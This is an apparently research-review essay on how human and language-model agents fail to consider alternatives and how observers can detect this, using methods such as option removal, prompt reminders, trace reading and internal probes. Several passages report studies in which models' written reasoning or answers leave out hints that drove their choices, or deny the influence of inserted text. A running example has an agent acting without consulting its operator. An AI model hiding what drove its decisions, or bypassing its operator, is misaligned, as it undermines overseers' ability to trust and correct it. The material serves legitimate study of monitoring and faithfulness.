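In the account above, a person compares several options that come to mind. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks much of this comparison happens in sequence. In his account of the brain, a "thought generator" settles on one thought, which can include a plan, a memory and what the person is looking at. Other circuits predict what the thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste or pain. Older, mostly innate circuits combine these predictions with signals such as hunger into a single score, which he calls valence. If the score is positive, the thought stays and can lead to action. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and generates another, partly at random.

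A person who thinks "I'll go to the gym" and then "what if I went to the café instead?" has compared two options, but only because the café came to mind. If the new thought scores worse, the old one returns. Byrnes argues that the brain has to consider such thoughts one at a time because a complex thought involves most of the cortex, which cannot hold two such patterns at once. He expects an AI built on the same principles to do the same.

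This process closely resembles satisficing with an acceptance threshold of zero. The agent misses alternatives partly at random, because chance affects which thought comes next. The omissions become more systematic with experience, as the generator learns to stop producing thoughts that score badly. The agent may drop a plan with an unpleasant first step before it has thought as far as the benefit.

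An agent of this kind scores thoughts rather than actions, so the same action can get different scores depending on how the agent describes it. "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may score well, while "I'll go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" scores badly, although both describe the same trip. In the slow-service example, "wait for the operator" and "find out whether the data is safe" describe the same option, but the agent might drop it under one description and act on it under the other.

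Preferences that depend on how options are described can be circular. Byrnes imagines a prize with three options: (A) five lovely plates, (B) five lovely plates and ten ugly ones, and (C) five plates that are just all right.

| Choice | What the comparison brings to mind | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B has more plates | B |
| B or C | C's plates are better on average | C |
| C or A | A's plates are better on average | A |

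This breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirement that rankings not be circular. Byrnes notes that nobody has run this exact experiment. One reader objected that B is plainly better than C, since its owner could throw the ugly plates away. Byrnes replied that many people wouldn't think of splitting the set. If he is right, the circular ranking depends on the option "take B and keep only the good plates" being left out of the consideration set. He also expects intelligent agents to notice many of their circular preferences and correct them.

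Byrnes's account is open to doubt. He presents it as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. He also says that "we do things exactly when they have positive valence" should sound almost like a tautology, so behaviour alone can hardly refute it. The testable claim is that the brain contains a signal that does what he describes.

Recent work on monkeys raises a problem for any theory in which each option is scored overall before being compared with others. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, showed monkeys options with a separate cue for each attribute. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region long associated with economic value, tracked the value of the attribute a monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. Hayden (2025), in *Compare first,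 evaluate later*, takes this as evidence that comparison may come before evaluation, the reverse of the standard order.

However, those monkeys had the options in front of them, so the result is weak evidence about how an option comes to mind. It also concerns one region, while Byrnes's score draws on circuits elsewhere in the brain. *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* supports him more, because it suggests that people may evaluate options in sequence by default, even when they aren't looking at them. For language-model agents, Byrnes's account is at best an analogy, since a model can write down four options and refer back to all of them.

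### Plans that screen out options

An agent that has made a plan has a good reason to stop considering alternatives. If it reconsidered every decision at every step, it would never finish anything, and the world would change while it was thinking. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) bases a design for artificial agents on this idea. For example, someone who has decided to attend a meeting can work out how to get there and ignore options that would make them miss it.

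In their design, one component proposes ways to carry out the current plan and another proposes options in response to changes in the world. Each option then goes through a filter that checks whether it is compatible with the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about options that pass. It ignores the rest, unless an option meets one of a set of conditions called the filter override, such as a sign of serious danger. The override only puts the option up for deliberation, and the agent may still decide to keep its plan. Five things can happen:

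| Compatible with the plan? | Triggers the override? | Would deliberation change the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent changes its plan |
| No | Yes | No | The agent deliberates and keeps its plan |
| No | No | No | The agent saves the effort |
| No | No | Yes | The agent misses a better option |
| Yes | – | – | The agent considers the option |

It can be right for an agent to leave some options unconsidered, even if it occasionally misses a better one, just as it can be right to skip a calculation. If considering a type of option reduces utility by 1 and changing the plan gains 20, the agent does best to ignore any type with less than a 1 in 20 chance of changing the plan.

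In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani points out that the override, which triggers reconsideration, has to be an imperfect guide. It must take much less computation than deliberation, or it saves nothing, and if it predicted the result of deliberation perfectly, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough on some single dimension that it can check with almost no computation. If you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical and your favourite artist announces a concert at home, the artist's name alone is enough to make you reconsider. An option with no outstanding feature, whose merit appears only when the agent adds everything up, would not trigger reconsideration. The override misses such options systematically, and a designer can predict many of these omissions by reading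 its conditions.

How readily an agent should reconsider depends on its surroundings. Researchers studied this in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear as it works. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who introduced Tileworld in 1990, observed that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is very simple.

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider after every step, and found that no single level of commitment was best in all conditions. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rechecking plans that were still sound. Cautious agents improved relative to bold ones when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because they could abandon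 a goal that had disappeared or switch to a better one.

In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (October 2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues varied how far ahead a language model agent planned in a building or household it could not fully see. A conservative agent relied only on what it had been told or had observed, and extended its plan as it learned more. An aggressive agent guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned only when the simulator rejected an action. The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

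Both strategies solved about as many problems. In the building, aggressive agents had far more failed attempts but needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had statistics about the layout, such as that one room lay west of another 83% of the time. Without them, they saved few calls. Models that translated the problem into a formal planning language treated the statistics almost as facts, which is risky in a long plan. If a plan depends on five independent guesses that are each right 83% of the time, all five are right only about 39% of the time (0.83⁵).

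The experiment's aggressive agent in effect has an override that only failure triggers, though the experiment doesn't measure when an agent should reconsider. A poor route that works never triggers the override, and neither does a cure that works without a correct diagnosis, like the cures in the previous section.

### Training that narrows the proposals

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to produce answers that people prefer. This second stage can make some alternatives much rarer even if nobody dislikes them. In a standard form of this training, the model earns a reward for preferred answers and a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best trade-off gives each answer y the probability

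P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and β sets how strong the penalty is. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who rate answers favour familiar text. If the reward therefore includes a bonus of α × log P_old(y), the formula becomes

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(y)/β)

where q(y) is the part of the reward that reflects quality. Any exponent above 1 makes common answers commoner and rare ones rarer.

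Suppose a model knows four equally good repairs and α/β is 2, so the exponent is 3:

| Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80.4% |
| B | 30% | 17.4% |
| C | 15% | 2.2% |
| D | 5% | 0.08% |

Twenty independent attempts would include repair D at least once 64% of the time before the extra training, and 1.6% of the time afterwards. The model retains information about D and might describe it well if someone asked. Each draw is still random, but the bias is systematic because it always makes the same answers less likely.

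Different models also narrow to similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. This agrees with the earlier finding that frontier models tend to propose similar scientific hypotheses. But the models share much of their training text, so their similarity doesn't show how much of the narrowing comes from preference training.

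Training on tasks with checkable answers can also narrow the range of methods a model tries. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given many attempts, often hundreds. This suggests that training had concentrated the attempts on methods that usually worked and had dropped some that worked only occasionally.

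This has the same structure and justification as the filter in people's minds. A user who wants one answer is better off with the trained model, but the trained model does worse on unusual problems and when an agent can make many attempts. Many attempts can also produce a correct final answer by luck, particularly in mathematics, so some of the original models' advantage may not reflect useful methods.

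The loss is not inevitable, either. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, with measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and training methods have changed since, so they are better evidence of how narrowing can happen than of how narrow the strongest models of late 2026 are.

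### Options the agent cannot represent

An agent may also miss an alternative because it lacks the concept altogether. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø set out a theory of this in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). They build the list of hypotheses from the actions and results the agent knows about. Each hypothesis pairs every action with the result it would have.

An agent that knows two actions, restarting and rolling back, and two results, "fixed" and "still slow", has 2² = 4 hypotheses. If it learns that data loss is a possible result, it has 3² = 9. If it instead learns of a third action, such as switching to a spare server, it has 2³ = 8. Before it learns that data loss is possible, the agent has no hypothesis in which data loss occurs, so it can't give data loss any probability, even a low one. This is an extreme form of systematic omission.

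Karni and Vierø's axioms imply that when an agent discovers a new possible result, the old hypotheses keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the agent had thought that a restart and a rollback would both work with probability 0.6, only the restart with probability 0.3, and only the rollback with probability 0.1. If it then discovers that data loss is possible and gives 0.2 to hypotheses involving it, the old probabilities fall to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new hypotheses should get.

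*Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) extends the theory to agents that suspect they are missing something. Such an agent can include "something I can't describe" as a possible result and give it a probability and a utility. It can then prefer a reversible action without knowing what might go wrong. This helps only if the agent gives that result enough weight, and an experiment from 1978 suggests that people give it too little.

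Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. People estimated what share of failures each main branch accounted for, including a branch for all other problems. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a tree with three of the main branches removed:

| Cause | Full tree | Without starting, ignition and vandalism | Without battery, fuel and engine |
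|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | – |
| Vandalism | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |

The share people gave to "all other problems" rose to only 14% in one short tree and 23% in the other. If they had noticed what was missing and moved its share there, it would have risen to 47% and 61%. Instead, they mostly spread the missing share over the branches they could see. In the tree without the starting system, ignition and vandalism, they rated the battery about 1.4 times as likely as the fuel system, the same ratio as in the full tree. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

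Part of the shift may reflect how people sorted the causes. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably put a starter that won't turn under "battery". But such sorting could hardly explain why people who saw no branches for the battery, the fuel system or the engine put only 23% under "all other problems".

These people already had the concepts, since anyone who drives knows that a car can have a flat battery or run out of fuel. But an agent that has never come across a cause can't recall it, even when reminded that the list may be incomplete. A language model has read about most common faults, so the facts it hasn't come across are most likely to be ones that exist only where it is working, such as an undocumented program that keeps a company's unsaved orders in memory.

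## How can an observer tell that an alternative was never considered?

The command to roll back the slow web service is the same however the agent came to issue it without asking the operator. The agent may never have thought of asking. It may have thought of it but dropped the idea before working out its value, perhaps because asking usually wastes time. Or it may have worked out the value of asking and got it wrong.

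A reminder may be enough for an agent that overlooked the option of asking, but an agent that undervalued it needs better estimates. An agent that thinks of asking but drops the idea without evaluating it will keep doing so until something makes it stop and evaluate. This still counts as an omission, because the consideration set contains only the options the agent evaluates.

### Taking an option away

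*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how an observer can use choices alone to infer that an agent considered an option. The observer removes an option that the agent didn't choose. If the agent's choice then changes, it must have considered the removed option, because removing an option it had overlooked would have made no difference. The agent must also prefer its original choice to the removed option.

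Suppose an observer controls which actions the agent may take, and sees these choices:

| Available | Choice |
|---|---|
| Roll back, restart, ask | Roll back |
| Roll back, restart | Roll back |
| Restart, ask | Restart |
| Roll back, ask | Ask |

The agent chooses rolling back over restarting, restarting over asking, and asking over rolling back when offered two options at a time, so no single ranking fits its choices. It chooses rolling back when all three options are available, but asking when restarting is removed. The agent must therefore have considered restarting when it had all three options, and it prefers rolling back to restarting.

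The agent's choices don't show whether it considered asking, the best of the three options. It may rank asking first but fail to think of it whenever restarting is possible. Or it may rank asking last and think of rolling back only when restarting is also possible. In that case, it may have considered all three options when all were available and misjudged the value of asking. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that both explanations fit a pattern of this form.

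If removing an option doesn't change what an agent chooses, the agent may have overlooked that option, or considered and rejected it. So when an agent's choices all fit one ranking, an observer can't tell from them whether it compares every option each time or looks only at the one it takes.

Several choices together can sometimes prove that an agent overlooked an option. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a supermarket has two aisles with room for two products each, and a shopper visits only the first aisle. With products x, y, z and t in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and she takes z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and she takes x. When z sells out too, t moves in and she takes t. The first change shows that she prefers z to y, and the second that she prefers x to z, so she must prefer x to y. But x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and when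 only those two are in stock, y gets the first aisle and she takes y. She can't have considered x, although someone who inferred her preferences from that choice alone would conclude that she prefers y.

All of this rests on one assumption. If Γ(S) is the consideration set when the options in S are available, then

Γ(S without x) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

The condition is that removing an option the agent wasn't considering doesn't change which options it considers. This holds for an agent that looks only at the three cheapest suppliers, and for one that weighs the effort of examining each option against the likely benefit. It fails if the agent learns something from which options are listed, or if a shorter list makes the remaining options easier to notice, as when products are removed from a crowded shelf. It could easily fail for a language model, because deleting one line of a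 prompt moves the lines after it, and some of the models in the hotel experiment chose by list position.

The theory also assumes that an agent always makes the same choice from the same list. If a model is equally likely to roll back or ask, one run with each list will show a change half the time, so the observer needs many runs with each list before treating a change as evidence.

### Watching the search

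The observer can learn more by watching a choice develop. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, offered students lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums of money. Each sum was written in words as a calculation with three or seven additions and subtractions, so finding its value took effort. Even with no time limit, students missed the best option 38% of the time and lost 17% of the maximum payoff on average.

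In a second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any point during two minutes. Their payment was the value of the option they had selected at a random moment, so they had reason to keep the best option found so far selected. For 68 of the students, the selections mostly rose in value, as they would if the students examined one option at a time. Most stopped searching when they reached a fairly steady threshold, which Caplin and colleagues estimated at $6.36 for 10 complicated options and $15.54 for 40 simple ones.

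The students might instead have examined every option and miscalculated. Caplin and colleagues fitted a model that assumed this and rejected it. When students chose among 40 complicated options, the model predicted that they would miss the best one 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. Errors large enough to explain the final choices would also have made students switch to worse options more often than they did. This is good evidence that omission caused many of the mistakes, but it comes from the pattern across many choices and can't show whether omission caused any particular mistake. The researchers also knew the exact value of every option, and their method can't detect an option that a student examined but never selected.

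Eye-tracking can detect some alternatives that a person never considered. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, found that people were good at choosing the best of the items they had looked at. So when such a person misses the best item available, they most likely never looked at it.

A language-model agent leaves a similar record in its log of tool calls. According to Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, a satisficing agent should choose the last option it examined, unless it has examined them all. An agent that opens ten hotel pages and books the tenth fits this pattern, while one that goes back and books the fourth was probably comparing options.

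A log records what an agent opened, but not whether the agent evaluated it. For example, the planted solutions appeared in the logs of agents that ignored them. The log is even less useful for an option such as asking the operator, which has no page to open, because an agent can consider and reject it without leaving any record outside its reasoning.

### Naming the option

A more direct test is to run the agent again from the same point and tell it about the missing option. For the slow service, the observer could add "You can also ask the operator whether a restart is safe." If the agent had never thought of asking, but values options correctly once it considers them, it will now ask, because asking is worth 8.4 and rolling back is worth 7. If it had already considered asking, but believed the delay would lower the value of asking by 3 instead of 1, it will value asking at 6.4 and still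 roll back.

If an agent switches to asking after being reminded that it can ask, this suggests that it hadn't evaluated that option before. The switch doesn't show whether the agent had failed to think of asking or had thought of it and dropped it without evaluating it, because the reminder could prompt an evaluation in either case.

The sentence must not give the agent new facts. An agent that had considered asking but assumed the operator was asleep might take the sentence to mean that the operator is awake, and switch for that reason. The original prompt should therefore already state that the operator is on duty.

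A bigger problem is that naming an option can persuade an agent to take it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, navigate a grid by moving left, right, up or down. They interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second-favourite move was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, its preference always switched to the named move. When that probability was at least 95%, its preference still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6%.

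The model knew all four moves, so the added sentence can't have supplied a missing one. An observer who took every switch as a sign that the model had overlooked a move would have been wrong each time. But saying that a move is correct is a much stronger claim than saying that it exists, so a plain reminder should persuade less often, though the experiment doesn't show how much less.

To check whether naming an option persuades the agent to choose it, the observer can name an inferior option in a separate set of runs. The added sentence could be "You can also ask the operator which version is running, then roll back." The delay subtracts 1 and the answer tells the agent nothing useful, so this option is worth 6. It sounds as responsible as asking about the restart, which matters because a model might accept any suggestion that sounds careful.

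| Agent that originally rolled back | When told it can ask about the restart | When told it can ask about the version |
|---|---|---|
| Never thought of asking about the restart | Switches | Rolls back at once |
| Thought of it and dropped it | Switches | Rolls back at once |
| Considered it and undervalued it | Rolls back | Rolls back at once |
| Takes whatever someone suggests | Switches | Switches |

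Real results will be less clear-cut. Suppose the agent asks the useful question in 5 of 100 runs when the prompt doesn't name it and in 65 when it does, while the useless question goes from 0 runs to 20. Suggestion can then account for about 20 of the 60 extra runs. A plausible explanation for the other 40 is that the agent would not have considered the useful question if the prompt hadn't named it.

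The inferior option can also change what else the agent considers. Marketing researchers have often found that adding a plainly worse product makes people switch between two others, and Masatlioglu and colleagues show that this could happen because the worse product draws attention to one of them. Similarly, a mention of the operator might remind the agent that it could ask about the restart. The observer should therefore record every choice in the control runs, not just whether the agent takes the option named. If the agent starts asking about the restart without anyone suggesting it, that is further evidence that it had not considered asking before.

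The same test works for a fact the agent may have missed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts and ran each version 30 times to find out what drove a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program that picks a random whole number and whose inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the program gives numbers from 2 to 11, but the model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9.

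Adding a comment that explained what the inputs actually did reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%, while renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced it to about 3%. The model therefore wasn't missing information. It had worked through each step of the program correctly before giving the wrong range, so the error was a misjudgement, and a reminder was the wrong way to fix it.

### Reading the trace

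If an agent writes that asking the operator would take a minute and could prevent data loss, it has thought of asking. Counting the alternatives in a trace is therefore a natural way to measure how widely an agent thought, and the cloud diagnosis study used this count to label runs as anchored.

A missing mention is harder to interpret, because its strength as evidence depends on how often agents write about the options they consider. Suppose an option is equally likely to have been considered or never considered. If agents write about 90% of the options they consider, finding no mention of this one raises the probability that it was never considered to 1/(1 + 0.1) = 91%. If they write about 30%, the probability rises to only 1/(1 + 0.7) = 59%.

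Nobody has measured this percentage directly, but there is plenty of evidence that written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses when it was first in the list, but in only 4 when it was last. The model's reasoning was that the show had been a big hit. Someone reading this would think the model had compared the shows by popularity, when their order mattered more.

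The paper also cites a study, first released in 2025, in which Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in frontier models without planting misleading clues. For example, a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

Reasoning traces may be least complete in the kind of work that agents do. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models clues to a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's trace included a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, traces included this decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also included the decision less often when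 the models had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.

An agent learns much of what it knows in these ways. But the test Gema and colleagues used is strict, since a model could mention the user's preference and still fail if it didn't write that it would act on that preference. Their figures therefore don't show how often a model leaves out an option altogether.

An agent's final answer is a much worse guide to what it considered than its full reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. In 55.4% of cases the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned such hints in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned them in 99.3% of its reasoning and 79.9% of its answers.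 Both papers searched for keywords, so a match shows that the model wrote about the hint, not that it admitted being influenced.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably show whether it considered an alternative. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted text into models' reasoning. The text reliably changed the models' answers, but when asked, the models rarely acknowledged its influence. A question such as "Did you consider asking the operator?" also names the option, so the agent may evaluate it for the first time while composing its reply.

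### Alternatives that appear too late

A trace can also make an agent seem to have considered more than it did. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. A model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the reasoning ended. This sentence typically came 13 to 23% of the way through the reasoning for gemma-4-26B and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on to question and recheck the answer, but this had almost no effect on it.

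To test this, the researchers randomly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. Changing 20% of the numbers after the jump left the answer the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the reasoning up to the jump and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. An alternative that first appears late in a trace is therefore weaker evidence that the choice was still open than one that appears early.

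It is still some evidence. A check that finds no error will leave the answer unchanged, even if the model would have changed its answer on finding one. A late preference can be reversible, since the sentences Okcu and colleagues added often changed the preferred move even when the model was at least 95% confident.

Forced answers can also reveal hypotheses that a reader of the trace might miss. The models sometimes gave an answer with high confidence and later abandoned it. When gpt-oss-20b tried the same mathematics problem more than once, its attempts shared most of these temporary answers (a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets). Because the model can give any answer, this method might reveal a hypothesis that the observer hadn't thought of. But it shows only the model's top-ranked answer at each moment. An agent could consider asking the operator but never give that as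 a forced answer, because it ranked second throughout.

### Separating what an agent believes from what it does

Okcu and colleagues investigated whether gpt-oss-20b made bad moves because it represented the grid inaccurately or because it failed to act on an accurate representation. To reach the goal, the model had to collect a key and go through a locked door. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. They also inferred from its moves the value it assigned to each situation.

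Let V(s, a) be the value of action a when s is the true state, and let E stand for the average over the states the agent believes possible. The expected loss Δ, compared with an agent that knows the true state, splits into two parts:

Δ = R + I

R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, chosen action)]

I = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)]

R, the belief-action gap, is how much the agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. I is how much it would gain from knowing the state before choosing.

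The slow service shows how the split works, and what it misses. If restarting and rolling back are the only actions, an agent that knew the true state would get 9.4 on average:

| Actions the observer lists | Action chosen | Δ | R | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, roll back | Restart | 11.4 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Restart, roll back | Roll back | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Restart, roll back, ask | Roll back | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1 |

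The agent that rolls back seems to have no belief-action gap until the observer adds asking to the list of options. The gap then equals the agent's regret of 1.4. An observer who has overlooked the same option as the agent will therefore find no gap. This problem can't arise in the grid, where there are only four moves and the model represents all of them, so the experiment doesn't test whether this method can find a missing option.

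Okcu and colleagues compared the move the model made after reasoning with the one it made when forced to choose before any reasoning. They analysed 3,194 decisions, of which 762 were in states that the probes had not seen in training:

| Average per decision | All, before reasoning | All, after reasoning | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
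| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

After reasoning, the model's moves were more consistent with its beliefs, even though the probes read those beliefs less precisely. In new states, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The better moves therefore don't seem to have come from a clearer picture of the grid. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall anyway.

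These figures depend on how well the researchers recovered the model's values. The values fitted before reasoning predicted 29.2% of moves in new states, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the values fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Some of the fall in R may come from this difference in fit.

The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move by forcing a choice at many points in its reasoning. The preference changed six times on average before settling, typically 49% of the way through. In the 753 decisions where the model also wrote down a clear commitment, its preference nearly always settled before it wrote the commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. In between, someone reading the text would have thought the choice was still open.

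An observer who suspects that a model never considered a particular option could train a probe to look for that option in the model's internal activity. But finding it there would not prove that the model had weighed it. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided a model was from its internal activity, yet pushing that activity towards a particular move produced the move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size.

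Some newer tools don't need a list of options, because they describe a model's internal activity in words or as a set of active concepts. Karvonen and colleagues gave three such tools to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour of another model, either Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. Claude predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the transcript alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

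This is discouraging, but it may not apply to unspoken alternatives, because in that test something in the prompt caused the behaviour. Similar tools have done well at finding a secret word that researchers had trained a model to hide, because the word was active inside the model but appeared nowhere in the text. An option that an agent considers but doesn't mention would be more like the secret word than like a phrase in the prompt. To test this, researchers would need cases where they know that the model silently considered an option.

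### When separate runs look alike

Another internal measure compares several runs of the same task. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B (released in 2024) answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. They measured how similar the model's internal activity was across runs at the fourth step. When the activity was more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35).

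Runs that had retrieved similar documents were in similar internal states and went on to behave alike, which explains much of the link between internal activity and variation in behaviour. The similarity of the retrieved text (−0.63) predicted this variation better than internal activity did, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the link with internal activity was no longer distinguishable from zero. On the hard questions, there was no link even before this adjustment (−0.02).

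The measure also doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that the model usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. Ten runs will look alike whether they all leave out the option of asking the operator or all consider it and reject it for the same reason.

Agreement between runs can at least help an observer choose a test. If some runs ask the operator and others don't, the observer can compare their traces to see where they diverge. If no run asks, more runs are unlikely to help, and it is better to name the option to the agent.

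## What makes agents consider more alternatives, and does it improve their choices?

An observer can tell an agent about a missing option only if the observer has thought of it. Researchers have therefore tried to make agents find alternatives themselves, by changing the scaffold or training the model. Several of these methods raised scores a lot, but often because the agent judged its options better or worked through a list it already had, rather than because it found more options.

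### Listing alternatives first

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that adds alternatives to every action the agent drafts. A separate call to the model predicts the result of each option, including the draft, but is not allowed to recommend one. Ordinary code makes the choice. In ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory, the model proposes up to four alternatives. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, code generates the alternatives by combining the permitted commands with objects the agent has seen.

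The scaffold also learns rules from experience, such as that a fridge cools an object only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. A rule can influence choices only after it has held for at least two different objects in at least two tasks. A control version kept the alternatives and predictions but used no learned rules:

| Tasks and model | Basic agent | Alternatives and predictions | Full version |
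|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.6% | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 46.3% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.6% | 46.7% | 64.4% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 53.3% | 71.1% |

Listing options and predicting their outcomes, without other changes, raised two of the four scores and lowered two. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 gained 12 percentage points and Haiku lost 9. When the agents could also look up records of earlier tasks, GPT-5.4 again gained 12 points and Haiku lost 2. A weaker model may do worse with more options because it judges the extra ones badly. But each score is based on 90 tasks, so Haiku's losses could be due to chance.

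The predictions come from the same model as the draft, so they tend to repeat its mistakes. In one ALFWorld task, the control agent was holding a mug across the kitchen from the fridge. It predicted that the command to cool the mug would work, but nothing happened, and it did not recover within its limit of 50 decisions. With the learned rule, the agent walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

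Wang and colleagues tested the method with parts removed in a grid world with a locked door and three keys, where the key that matches the door's colour never works. With Haiku, the full version solved 79% of episodes. Removing either the learned rules or the experiments that test possible rules reduced this to 0.4%. The list still included other keys, but the model expected the matching key to work and never changed its draft choice. Wang and colleagues designed these puzzles to contradict a model's expectations, so the gap would be smaller in more ordinary environments.

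The full version makes two model calls per decision in ALFWorld, about six in ScienceWorld and 8.5 in the grid world. Better choices can offset some of these extra calls. In the grid world, the full version used 98 calls per episode, compared with 178 for the control version, because it needed far fewer decisions.

### Calculating expected utility explicitly

If the trouble is bad judgement, an obvious remedy is to make the agent do the calculation. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, split it into four steps:

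1. The model lists unknown factors that affect the user's goal, with a few possible values for each. A state is one combination of values.
2. It rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code converts the ratings into probabilities and draws a sample of states.
3. The model ranks small batches of options, each paired with a state, by how well they serve the goal. Code fits a utility to every pair from these rankings.
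4. Code averages each option's utility over the sampled states and picks the highest.

Ten factors with three values each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, which is why the method draws a sample.

With this method, GPT-4 picked the most valuable crop from a list 73.3% of the time and the best-performing stock 64.2% of the time. o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when simply asked to choose. The method cost 9 to 37 cents per decision, compared with 21 cents for o1-preview.

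These scores are less reliable than they look. The 120 crop problems were all the possible combinations of two or more of seven fruits, judged on a single season. That season's best fruit appears in 63 of them, so an agent that happened to believe that fruit was best could score 52.5% from that belief alone. A choice also counted as right only if it turned out best, which is different from having the highest expected utility.

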